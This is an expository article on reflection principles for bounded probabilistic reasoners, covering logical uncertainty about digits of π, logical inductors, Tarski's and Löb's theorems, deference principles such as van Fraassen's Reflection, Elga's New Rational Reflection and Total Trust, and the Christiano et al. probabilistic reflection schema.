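# Reflection principles for bounded probabilistic reasoners: estimating what an idealised reasoner would conclude with far more computation

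## What does the reasoner want to know, and why can it not compute it?

A reflection principle for a bounded reasoner is a rule that ties the reasoner's current probabilities to those a much stronger, idealised reasoner would give to the same claims. The bounded reasoner has a fixed limit on computing time. The idealised reasoner starts from the same axioms but has far more time, unlimited time, or a source of answers that no computer could supply. The subject belongs partly to mathematical logic and partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Mathematicians regularly face a similar situation when they form opinions about what a long calculation would show before anyone has done it, and some of those opinions are better than others.

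Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that follow from facts we already have, but that we have not had time to work out. Textbook probability theory deals instead with uncertainty about facts we have not observed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we cannot predict. If the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin, because thinking will not tell us how it landed. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we are uncertain only because we have not done the calculation. Most real problems involve both kinds of uncertainty.

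### A digit that nobody can reach

Let φₙ be the claim that the Ack(n,n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function starts from adding one and builds each new level by repeating the previous one, which gives addition, multiplication, exponentiation, towers of exponents and so on. It eventually grows faster than any of these levels. In its usual form, Ack(3,3) is 61, and a table of digits shows that the 61st digit after the decimal point is a 5, so φ₃ is false. Ack(4,4) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so from n = 4 onwards φₙ is still easy to write down but hopeless to check.

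A reasoner with enough time would do the calculation and give φₙ a probability of 0 or 1. A bounded reasoner should give it a probability of 0.1 if 7s fill about a tenth of these positions and no quick method predicts which ones.

Suppose the bounded reasoner is asked instead what probability the reasoner with enough time would give to φₙ. It knows that the answer is 0 or 1, and it thinks 0 is nine times as likely as 1. The most likely answer is 0, but the expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So the bounded reasoner's best estimate of the stronger reasoner's probability is 0.1, although the stronger reasoner is certain not to give that value.

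The bounded reasoner should report the expected value, 0.1, rather than the most likely value, 0, even though the idealised reasoner's answer will be either 0 or 1. If it reported the most likely value for each of the ten possible digits, it would give every digit probability 0, although one of them must be correct. The expected values, at 0.1 each, add up to 1 as they should. A reasoner that adopted the value 0 would also lose money by betting. It would be willing to sell, for one cent, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and would lose nine cents a ticket on average. The expected value also does better on squared error, the square of the gap between estimate and answer, but its average is only slightly lower, at 0.09 against 0.10 for the estimate 0.

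This also works if the stronger reasoner computes only enough to learn whether the digit is odd. It then gives φₙ a probability of 0.2 if the digit is odd, since 7 is one of five odd digits, and 0 if it is even. The bounded reasoner gives the two cases equal probability, so its expectation of the stronger reasoner's probability is again 0.1.

In symbols, with P for the bounded reasoner's probabilities, Q for the idealised reasoner's, and E for an expectation taken with the bounded reasoner's own probabilities:

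P(φ) = E[Q(φ)]

The reasoner's probability for φ should equal its expectation of the idealised reasoner's probability for φ. If it expected that probability to be higher than its current one, it would already have a reason to raise its current probability.

Q(φ) is itself a logical fact, fixed by the definition of Q, so the bounded reasoner is logically uncertain about it for the same reason that it is uncertain about φ. The equation requires only that the reasoner's probability for φ equal the value it expects Q(φ) to have, which does not determine what that probability should be. A reasoner that gave φₙ a probability of 0.6, and expected the idealised reasoner to give 0.6 on average, would satisfy the equation and could still be badly wrong about π. Showing that the reasoner's probabilities are calibrated to the digits of π needs a separate argument.

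A bounded reasoner also usually cannot achieve exact equality. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version for logical inductors, programs that revise their probabilities each day so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. In their version, Q is the same program on a later day, and the gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as the days pass.

### Why a coherent reasoner knows too much

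The obvious candidate for Q is a reasoner whose probabilities respect logic perfectly. A logically possible world assigns true or false to every sentence without conflicting with the axioms. Probabilities are coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over these worlds so that each sentence's probability is the weight of the worlds in which it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues take an equivalent test from the logician Haim Gaifman: a sentence that the axioms prove has probability 1, a sentence that they refute has probability 0, and when two sentences cannot both hold, the probability that either holds is the sum of their probabilities.

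Under this definition, a reasoner cannot be uncertain about a claim merely because it hasn't done the calculation. If the digit in φₙ is a 7, then a calculation proves it, so φₙ holds in every possible world and has probability 1. The same conclusion follows from the rule that when A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Any logical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Giving such a claim the sensible probability of 0.1 therefore breaks the laws of probability. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) concludes more generally that coherent probabilities cannot represent uncertainty about what a computation outputs.

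The traditional argument for coherence is that an incoherent reasoner will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, a bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't in order to arrange one. Someone who has computed the digit can take money from someone who gives a probability of 0.1. That loss results from the reasoner's limited computing time, and it leaves open whether 0.1 was a poor estimate given the time available.

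One could relax the rule and require B to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking suggested something similar in 1967. But the relaxed rule doesn't apply before the proof is found, which is the only period of interest here. A program could give a theorem any probability until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still count as coherent in the long run. For φ₄, any computer we could build would stop working before the long run began.

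Coherence may also be the wrong goal. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines proving a theorem of logic, checking the proof several times, and then hearing that a friend has been slipping people a drug that causes unnoticed reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it. Complete confidence in the theorem now seems irrational, even for someone in the unaffected 1% whose proof is sound, yet coherence requires it. Christensen worries that a reasoner with grounds for self-doubt might become less rational by moving closer to coherence. He accepts that an unattainable ideal can still be worth approaching, just as efficiency is worth having in a car even though no car is perfectly efficient.

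That seems right as a warning against imitating Q, but it is a weaker objection to estimating Q. A bounded reasoner can treat coherent probabilities as the quantity it is trying to estimate while still doubting its own arithmetic, just as someone can estimate the exact length of a table without claiming to measure it exactly.

### Which stronger reasoner?

The literature puts several quite different things in the place of Q, and results about one of them often fail for another.

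| Idealised reasoner | Its probability for φₙ | Can a program compute its probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| A later stage of the same program | About 0.1 until the calculation finishes, then 0 or 1 | Yes, given the extra time |
| The limit of that program | 0 or 1 | No, but a program can approach them |
| A self-describing probability function | 0 or 1, if its axioms include arithmetic | No, if its axioms include arithmetic |
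| A machine with a reflective oracle | 0 or 1 | No, but for some oracles a program can approach them |

The later stage is the most modest of these. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a reasoner to someone filling in a large spreadsheet, one column of probabilities a day, with more computing time each day. Every column is computable, but the reasoner does not have enough computing time today to work out one far to the right. It can wait and find out how good its guess about that column was. In the other three cases it cannot get this feedback, at least on claims that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

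The probability a logical inductor gives each sentence φ converges to a limit P∞(φ). These limits are coherent, so no program can compute them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the general fact that no computable distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. To see why, suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic to within a quarter. It would give every theorem at least three quarters and every refutable sentence at most a quarter, so it would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. By a classical result in logic, no program can do that. A program can still produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value, but with no signal to mark the point after which the guesses stay close. Logicians call such a value limit-computable. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical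 inductor satisfies the central equation with P∞ as the idealised reasoner, and noted that this "does not happen by default".

A self-describing probability function assigns coherent probabilities to the sentences of a language that includes a symbol for the function, so some sentences are about the function's own values. Paul Christiano and three co-authors proved in 2013 that there is such a function that describes its own values correctly to any finite precision. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post announcing the result, describes the proof as nonconstructive, meaning that it gives no way to compute the function.

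The last candidate needs an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed type in a single step. A reflective oracle, introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves call the oracle. In the version used in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a question consists of a program that may toss coins, the string of bits the program has seen so far, and a threshold p. If the program is sure to halt with a 0 or a 1, the oracle answers 1 when the probability of the output 1 is above p and 0 when it is below, and it may answer at random when the two are equal. A program that computes the Ack(n,n)-th digit and prints 1 if it is a 7 and 0 otherwise eventually halts, so a single question with p set at one half decides φₙ.

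A reflective oracle is weaker than that suggests. When a program may run for ever, its chances of printing 0 and of printing 1 can add up to less than one, and the definition lets the oracle divide the missing probability between the two outputs in any proportion. For example, if a program waits for another program to halt before printing 1, and the wait never ends, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0 to 1, so its answer carries no information about halting. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that reflective oracles cannot serve as a general test for halting and are not computable, but that at least one is limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the limit-computability result to programs whose outputs come from a larger alphabet than 0 and 1.

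### Three uses of one word

"Reflection" means different things in the fields this subject draws on, and theorems about one meaning do not automatically apply to the others.

In proof theory, reflection principles express trust in a theory's own proofs. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, sets out the standard versions. The local reflection principle for a theory S consists of the statements "if S proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. The global principle is the single statement that everything S proves is true. Each version faces a well-known obstacle.

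The obstacle for the global principle is Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could write a sentence stating that the formula does not pick out that very sentence, which would then be true exactly when it was false. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, as *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes, but not for all sentences at once.

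Tarski's theorem also limits what a bounded reasoner can ask about. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probability functions that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function, because "has probability 1" would then define truth. A reasoner whose language is arithmetic therefore cannot describe such a function, let alone estimate it. If we require probability 1 only for what the axioms prove, definable functions exist, but they are still not computable. This is a good reason to tie coherence to provability rather than truth.

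Löb's theorem is the obstacle to the local principle. A consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" only when it also proves φ itself. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, refutes φ₃ by calculating the 61st digit of π, but it cannot prove that if it proved φ₃, then φ₃ would hold. Together with the refutation, that statement would imply that Peano arithmetic never proves φ₃ and is therefore consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

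Halbach gives a brief argument for a slightly weaker fact, that no consistent theory S proves every instance of its own local reflection principle. Take a sentence γ that is provably equivalent to "S does not prove γ". Then S proves that if it proves γ, γ is false. By local reflection, S also proves that if it proves γ, γ is true. S therefore proves that it does not prove γ. This is equivalent to γ, so S proves γ, and hence also proves that it proves γ, which is a contradiction.

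We can add the reflection principle for S to S as new axioms, but the resulting stronger theory lacks its own reflection principle, so we can repeat the step. Many logicians hold that anyone who accepts S is already committed to taking these steps. However, they are not safe for every consistent theory. If we add to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the resulting theory is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent once we add the statement that it is consistent. According to the post on Christiano's result, the matter came up in work on artificial intelligence because a program that would build a successor only after proving the successor's mathematics sound could prove this only for mathematics weaker than its own, so each generation would lose some strength.

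A second use of the word concerns the probabilities a function assigns to statements about its own values. The probabilistic reflection schema requires that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, P is certain that it does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls the existence of such a function a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The loophole depends on the intervals. The function can be certain that one of its values lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001 without being certain which side of 0.3 it falls on.

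In epistemology, reflection means deference to a better-informed self, as in Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, and the central equation expresses reflection in this sense. It ties one set of probabilities to another. A reasoner that gives a digit probability 0.1 because it expects 0.1 from a better calculator is therefore not vouching for itself in any way that Löb's theorem forbids. The paradoxes can still arise if the better-informed self is a later stage of the same program, because some of the claims on which the program might defer are then claims about its own future probabilities.

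## When should a reasoner adopt the probabilities of one that knows more?

Philosophers first worked out deference principles for people who expect to learn something. Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known one in 1984, for a person thinking about the opinions she will hold tomorrow. Let P be her probabilities today and Q her probabilities tomorrow. His Reflection principle requires, for every claim A and every number r:

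P(A | Q(A) = r) = r

The left side is her probability for A on the supposition that she will give A probability r. For example, her probability for rain at the weekend, supposing that she will be 70% sure of it tomorrow, should be 70%.

The equation can hold even when P and Q belong to different people. Gaifman, in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1988; conference version 1986), called Q an expert for P whenever it holds. Spohn (2023) remarks in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* that this definition makes it a tautology that one should trust experts, and that the question becomes which reasoners are experts for whom. In this section, "the idealised reasoner" and "the expert" both mean any candidate for that role, even one that turns out to be unreliable.

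The equation from the previous section, P(A) = E[Q(A)], follows from Reflection by the law of total expectation:

P(A) = Σ P(Q(A) = r) × P(A | Q(A) = r) = Σ P(Q(A) = r) × r = E[Q(A)]

The sums run over the values r that Q(A) might take. The first step splits A into cases according to the expert's probability, the second uses Reflection in each case, and the third is the definition of an expected value.

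The converse does not hold, because a reasoner can satisfy the expectation equation when estimating the opinions of something it ought to bet against. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an anti-expert in a setting with two equally likely worlds, a and b. The anti-expert gives whichever world is actual a probability of only 0.2. Its probability for a is therefore 0.2 in world a and 0.8 in world b, which averages to 0.5, the prior. The expectation equation holds, yet anyone who learns that the anti-expert's probability for a is 0.8 can conclude that a is false.

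### When Reflection follows

In simple cases, Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability. A friend rolls a die and sees only whether the number is even. She then gives a six probability 1/3 if it is even and 0 if it is odd. For someone who has not looked, the probability of a six given that the friend's probability is 1/3 is also 1/3, because the friend's probability is 1/3 only when the number is even.

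This depends on the friend reading the die correctly. If she misreads odd as even, or even as odd, one time in ten, her announcement of 1/3 should move our probability only to 0.3. It also depends on a shared prior. If the friend believes, for reasons we reject, that the die favours sixes, her figure includes a belief we do not want to adopt. Finally, the friend has to be certain what her own probabilities are, and this condition causes the most problems below.

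Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, uses these conditions to prove a theorem about one's future self. Reflection holds for a person who is certain that she will learn only truths and will update by conditioning, which means that her new probability for A will be today's probability for A given what she has learned. Briggs also assumes that she knows her present probabilities, that she accepts conditioning as the right way to update, and that exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence will be what she learns. The proof is that today's probability for A is r given each body of evidence that would leave her with probability r for A. Her probability for A given that she will end up at r is an average of these values, so it is also r. Her later self shares her prior because it conditions on the new evidence starting from today's probabilities.

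### Later selves that deserve no trust

Critics of Reflection look for cases where these conditions fail. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not already be 99% sure that she can fly. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. A person eating spaghetti knows she will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. She will then give probability 0.1 to having eaten it tonight, but she should be nearly certain of it now, while she is eating.

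These cases raise a difficulty because van Fraassen supported his principle with a betting argument. Suppose the prospective drug-taker thinks there is an even chance that she will take LSQ, and a probability of 0.01 that she will be able to fly if she does. Today a bookmaker pays her one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly, with the sale cancelled if she does not take the drug. If she takes it, he sells her a matching ticket tomorrow for 99 cents. The tickets cancel out, and she has lost 98 cents. The bookmaker also makes a 49-cent bet with her at even odds, which she wins if she takes the drug, so she ends up 49 cents poorer whether or not she takes it.

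Briggs replies that not every guaranteed loss reveals incoherence, because some reveal only self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, but someone who believes that she holds two such beliefs may be coherent, and even right about herself. The drug-taker loses money because she correctly expects her later probabilities to be bad.

Huttegger (2013) reaches a similar view while defending the principle in *In Defense of Reflection*. He takes the betting loss as a sign of a fault in how the person expects to change her mind, not as a reason to repair that fault by altering her present probabilities. On his account, a person who believes she will form her later opinions rationally cannot violate Reflection. He counts forgetting as a fault of this kind too, though it may be well worth accepting when perfect memory would take too many resources. Van Fraassen (1995)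 had already compared the critics' cases to that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his judgement. Spohn adds a reversed principle for such changes, under which a person who has forgotten something should treat her earlier self as the expert.

Briggs also gives a correction for experts whom one trusts only partly:

P(A | Q(A) = r) = r − D(r)

Here D(r) is the average amount by which r exceeds the probability that the evidence would support, over the cases in which the expert's probability is r. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi will report how a fair coin landed, and you will be completely persuaded. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and otherwise he is guessing. If he reports heads, you will be certain of heads, but the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. D(1) is therefore 0.05, and your probability today for heads, on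 the supposition that you will be certain of it, should be 0.95. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, D(0.99) equals the difference between 0.99 and today's probability that you can fly, so the news that you will believe you can fly doesn't change today's probability.

Briggs acknowledges that this formula follows from the probability axioms and so holds for every coherent reasoner. Like Bayes's theorem, it is useful for organising a calculation, but it cannot by itself show how far to trust anyone. D(r) can be near zero because the expert hardly ever errs, or because we expect its overestimates and underestimates to cancel. Briggs regards the second case as something of a lucky coincidence, which comes from having no useful information about how the expert will go wrong.

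Luc Bovens described a case that is closer to the mathematician's situation than any involving drugs. A scientist at a small university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens meant the example to suggest that she should wait for the contrary evidence before lowering her confidence. Briggs thinks she should lower it now, provided that she expects the evidence to be true and her response to it to be sound. That seems right, and the same goes for a mathematician who expects a longer calculation to refute a conjecture.

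### Experts who doubt themselves

A modest expert is a reasoner that is worth deferring to but is not certain that it is. *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga, 2013) gives the example of Bill, an airline pilot. Ground control warns him of a 99% chance that his air will soon run short of oxygen, which would make his probabilities slightly irrational without his noticing. His air in fact stays normal and his reasoning stays perfect. Bill should still doubt that it is perfect, because ignoring the warning would be overconfident.

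Reflection cannot accommodate an expert like Bill. In the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, the expert's probability for a might be 0.9 in world a and 0.2 in world b. Anyone who knows this and learns that the expert's probability for a is 0.9 can infer that they are in world a. Their probability for a should then be 1, but Reflection requires 0.9. The expert in world a cannot make the same inference because it is unsure that its own probability is 0.9. It leaves a 0.1 chance that it is in world b, where its probability for a would be 0.2.

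No reasoner who satisfies Reflection can leave open that the expert is modest, meaning uncertain what its own probabilities are. Let Q be the expert's probability function, and let q be one particular function that Q might be. In its full form, Reflection requires P(A | Q = q) = q(A) for every claim A. If A is the claim that Q = q, the left side is 1, so q must also assign probability 1 to Q = q. An expert whose function is q is therefore certain of its own probabilities.

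The expectation equation also fails. In the example, the expected value of the expert's probability for a is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, but the prior is 0.5. The gap can be much larger. Elga discusses an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps once a minute. After a quick glance at 12:17, you should be 99% sure that the time is within a minute of 12:17, with about a third of your confidence on each of 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. But if the time is 12:16 or 12:18, a rational viewer would centre her estimate there and give your three-minute window only about 66%. Your expectation of the rational probability for the window is therefore about 0.77, while your own probability is 0.99.

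Elga argues that this is reasonable, although it looks overconfident. If you learned that the rational probability was 66%, you would know that the time was 12:16 or 12:18, and therefore inside the window. The expert's probability gives you information about the question beyond the number itself, and averaging the possible numbers discards that information.

Elga's revised principle, which he calls New Rational Reflection, brings the information back:

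P(A | Q = q) = q(A | Q = q)

If we suppose that q is the expert's probability function, we should adopt the probabilities q would give after learning that fact. Elga takes the motivation from the philosopher Ned Hall, who pictured a panel of purported experts. If we suppose that Sherlock is the true expert but he doubts it, we are supposing something he does not know, so we should ask what he would think if he did know it. In the two-world example, the expert in world a would raise its probability from 0.9 to 1 on learning that it was the expert with 0.9. The revised principle correctly requires 1.

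Elga's principle also permits too much. The anti-expert that gives the actual world probability 0.2 would likewise raise it to 1 on learning which probability function it had, so a person with an even prior satisfies the principle towards it. The principle constrains only how we treat the opinions an expert would have after learning its own function, so it allows any view of the opinions the expert actually holds.

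### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions. To defer to someone, on their proposal, is to prefer that person's probabilities to one's own as a basis for any choice, with one's own goals held fixed. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t:

E[X | E_Q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

E_Q[X] is the expert's estimate of X. If we learn that this estimate is at least t, our own estimate should be at least t too. The condition also covers probabilities, because a claim can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Because the condition involves only a threshold, we can end up more confident than the expert, as we should in the example.

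To check the example, let X be worth x in world a and y in world b, with x > y. The expert's estimate is 0.9x + 0.1y in world a and 0.2x + 0.8y in world b. If t is no higher than the smaller estimate, we learn nothing from the estimate reaching t, and our own estimate of 0.5x + 0.5y exceeds t. If t is above the smaller estimate but no higher than the larger, we learn that we are in world a, where X is worth x, which is more than the expert's estimate. The same argument works when y is larger, so Total Trust holds. Total Trust fails for the anti-expert, whose probability for a reaches 0.8 only when a is false.

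| Principle | Modest expert: 0.9 for a in world a, 0.2 in world b | Anti-expert: 0.2 for a in world a, 0.8 in world b |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Fails | Fails |
| Expectation equation | Fails, 0.55 against 0.5 | Holds |
| Elga's principle | Holds | Holds |
| Total Trust | Holds | Fails |

Half of the theorem, that someone who violates Total Trust expects to lose by delegating some decision, has a short proof. Suppose Total Trust fails for some X and t, so that our estimate of X is below t given that the expert's is at least t. Suppose also that the expert must choose between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. It will choose X whenever its estimate is at least t, but in those cases we expect X to be worth less than the fixed sum, so we would do better to take the fixed sum ourselves. The other half, that someone who satisfies Total Trust never expects to lose by delegating, needs a longer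 argument.

The condition needs to cover all quantities. Dorst and colleagues found a three-world case in which a person satisfies the threshold condition for every claim, and even for every conditional probability, but should not delegate. The decision is whether to take a bet that wins 29 in one world, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in the third. The bet is worth at least 0.3 on average under every opinion the expert might hold, so the expert is sure to take it. Under the person's own probabilities, it loses 0.26 on average.

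They also describe which experts deserve Total Trust. One's own probabilities must be a weighted average of those the expert might have, which in the example means a prior for a between 0.2 and 0.9. Each probability function the expert might have must also be an average of the other functions it might have and what that function would become on learning that it was the expert's. The expert's 0.9 in world a qualifies because it lies between 1, its value after learning this, and 0.2, the alternative, whereas the anti-expert's 0.2 in world a fails because it does not lie between 1 and 0.8. All these results assume a finite number of worlds, which is a real restriction for a reasoner with opinions about infinitely many sentences.

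A further theorem shows that a person totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable here if each reasoner expects her own estimate to score better than any other particular number. In the two-world example, the person's squared error for a is always 0.25, while the expert's is 0.01 in world a and 0.04 in world b. However, Dorst and colleagues give a case in which someone expects the expert to have the smaller squared error on every claim, but still should not move her own estimate past a threshold on learning that the expert's is past it. Choosing an expert by its average squared error, as is common, therefore does not show that its probabilities are fit for every decision.

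### Experts in one field

Most experts deserve trust only on some questions. The local version of Total Trust applies the threshold condition to quantities that depend only on the answer to a given question, such as whether it will rain, and requires it in both directions, for "at most t" as well as "at least t". Local trust and local Reflection are not equivalent even for experts who are certain of their own probabilities, although the global versions of the two principles are equivalent for such experts.

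An example from Dorst and colleagues can be recast as a weather forecast with four equally likely situations. It rains in two of them, and the forecaster gives rain a probability of 1 in the first and 0.6 in the second. It stays dry in the third and fourth, where she gives rain 0.6 and 0 respectively. She always knows her own probabilities. If we learn that she gives rain 0.6, we should give it only 0.5, which violates Reflection. If we learn that her probability is at least 0.6, we should give rain 2/3, and if we learn that it is at most 0.6, we should give rain 1/3, so local trust still holds.

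We would also rather let her bet for us than bet using our prior of 0.5. We would not buy a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. She would buy it in three of the four situations, gaining 45 cents in two and losing 55 in one, for an average gain of almost 9 cents over all four. If we could hear her forecast before betting, we would do even better, because we would discount her forecast of 0.6.

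Our expectation of her probability for rain is 0.55, while our own probability is 0.5. A failure of the expectation equation therefore need not count against either party, even when the expert is certain of her own probabilities. The accuracy theorem holds locally, for one quantity at a time. The link to decisions is partly proved. Dorst and colleagues show that willingness to delegate every decision about a question implies local trust, but they only conjecture the converse. The threshold form also matters for bounded reasoners because the self-trust theorem for logical inductors uses it.

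### The ideal reasoner with the same evidence

If we should defer to someone better informed, we might also defer to the best reasoner we can conceive of. In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) proposes a principle called Ideal Reflection, which says that our expected values should match our expectation of an ideal agent's expected values. The ideal agent has exactly our evidence but reasons far more powerfully, over something close to a complete and maximally detailed set of hypotheses. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, speak of "the" expected value of a charity or a career, even though expected values are supposed to be subjective. Clifton wants to make sense of this usage, and interprets the phrase as referring to what the ideal agent would expect, which is a fact we can be uncertain about.

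People often cannot put numbers on their expectations, so Clifton states the principle for comparisons: we should expect X to be greater than Y if and only if we expect E*[X] to be greater than E*[Y], where E* is the ideal agent's expectation.

Clifton raises the objection that the ideal agent is hard to define. We would have to specify how it chooses its prior and how it treats evidence about its own place in the world. We might define it as the result of some process of reflection on these questions, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that there is probably no uniquely privileged process. Clifton concedes that if the concept turns out to make no sense, some part of the account would have to change.

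One reply is that a partly indeterminate ideal may be acceptable. Our expectations would then be partly indeterminate too, and we might have to admit that we have no idea whether many actions do more good than harm. Clifton thinks this may be a lesson of the principle, and asks its critics what they would replace it with. Presumably they can also imagine some reasoner to whom they would defer, and they would have to say which one.

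The strength of the objection depends heavily on the claim. Every ideal reasoner that accepts the axioms of arithmetic, and has time to use them, gives the same answer about a digit of π. But two such reasoners can differ on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and on almost any question about the long-run effects of a charity. We therefore don't need to specify the ideal agent's prior for a claim that some calculation would settle.

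### More computation and no new evidence

Clifton notes that Ideal Reflection resembles the law of total expectation but differs from it. The law concerns what we would believe after receiving more evidence, whereas Ideal Reflection concerns what we would believe if we reasoned better about the same evidence.

Abram Demski argues in *Reflective Bayesianism* that you can easily know that another reasoner is better informed than you, even when you both have the same evidence, if that reasoner is a computation. Suppose a task depends on the prime factors of a large number and you do not know them. You can justifiably trust a probability distribution whose description includes running an accurate factoring algorithm, and prefer it to your own, without knowing which probabilities it will give. Demski can find no justification for assuming, as an empiricist might, that gaining information requires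 observation, unless the reasoner has unlimited computing power and so has already worked out everything it could by thinking.

The worry about drugs and memory loss is also easier to answer here, because we can have better evidence that a computation is reliable than most people have about their own judgement tomorrow. We can check proposed factors by multiplying them, and we can sometimes prove a program correct before running it.

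The derivations earlier in this section still do not apply to bounded reasoners, because they assume that the person who defers is coherent. Let N be the product of two large unknown primes, and let A be the claim that the smaller one ends in 3. As with the digits of π, a coherent reasoner that knows N is already certain whether A is true and what the factoring program will output. The expectation equation then holds trivially, and conditioning on the output changes nothing. Briggs's theorem requires updating by conditioning, but conditioning therefore cannot represent what happens when someone finishes a calculation.

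A bounded reasoner can learn from running the program, but it has no guarantee that its probability for A matches its probability that the program will confirm A. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so it might reasonably give probability 0.25 to the program's confirming A. It could still give A itself 0.4, because it may not obey the laws of probability, and noticing the mismatch takes computation.

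The philosophers recognise this limit to different degrees. Spohn restricts his principles to empirical matters and says that his methods do not apply to the epistemology of the formal sciences. Huttegger's framework includes what he calls black-box learning, which assumes nothing about how new opinions arise and covers cases where someone is "just going to think about some topic". But before she starts thinking, that person must still have coherent probabilities, including probabilities for her later opinions.

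Part of the theory still applies if we treat the unknown result like the roll of a die. The reasoner can imagine four worlds, one for each possible last digit of the smaller prime, and give each a weight of 0.25, although only one of them is logically possible. The reasoner's probabilities are coherent within this small model, and Reflection follows as it did for the friend who saw whether the die was even. The estimates for digits of π in the previous section used the same method.

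The difficulty comes from having many such models at once. Suppose N ends in 1. Then the smaller prime ends in 3 exactly when the larger one ends in 7, because 7 is the only digit whose product with 3 ends in 1. A reasoner that has considered the two primes separately might give these claims probabilities of 0.25 and 0.3, and each figure could fit its own model perfectly. To remove every such conflict, the reasoner would have to find every logical connection among the claims it considers, which it has no time to do. One can hope to prove that a bounded reasoner's conflicts become small, at least those that a fast program could detect.

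## Can an idealised reasoner be right about its own probabilities?

An idealised reasoner with coherent probabilities respects every logical connection between sentences, but it can still be wrong about its own probabilities. Let P be its probability function, and suppose its language includes a symbol, Pr, meant to stand for P. Then P(φ) is a number, and "Pr(φ) < 0.5" is a sentence to which P gives a probability like any other. Coherence alone does not make the probabilities of such sentences agree with the actual value of P(φ). For example, a coherent P can give probability 1 to both φ and the sentence "Pr(φ) = 0".

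In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a coherent probability function can be right about its own values to any finite precision, though not exactly. They offered this as an alternative to two older responses to Tarski's theorem, which their draft describes in a passage MIRI quotes. The more popular response is to use a tower of languages, each of which can define truth only for the languages below it. The other is to accept that some sentences, such as "this sentence is false", are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors object that this second approach also leaves many useful sentences undefined, and that the language cannot express which sentences are undefined.

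### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

The strictest requirement would be that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

The left-to-right direction makes P assign probability 1 to every true statement that places one of its values between two rational numbers, and the right-to-left direction stops P from assigning probability 1 to any false statement of that form.

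No coherent function can satisfy both halves. In any language with enough arithmetic, we can construct a sentence G that the axioms prove equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". Suppose that P(G) is below 1. The left-to-right half, with any negative number as a, then requires P to assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. Now suppose that P(G) is 1. Then P also assigns probability 1 to the equivalent sentence "Pr(G) < 1", and the right-to-left half implies that P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

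### The schema that survives

Christiano and his co-authors kept only the left-to-right half, which is the probabilistic reflection schema:

a < P(φ) < b implies P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

The first part of the argument about G still works, so P(G) must be 1. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the false statement that Pr(G) is below 1. Without the right-to-left half, this is an error but no longer a contradiction.

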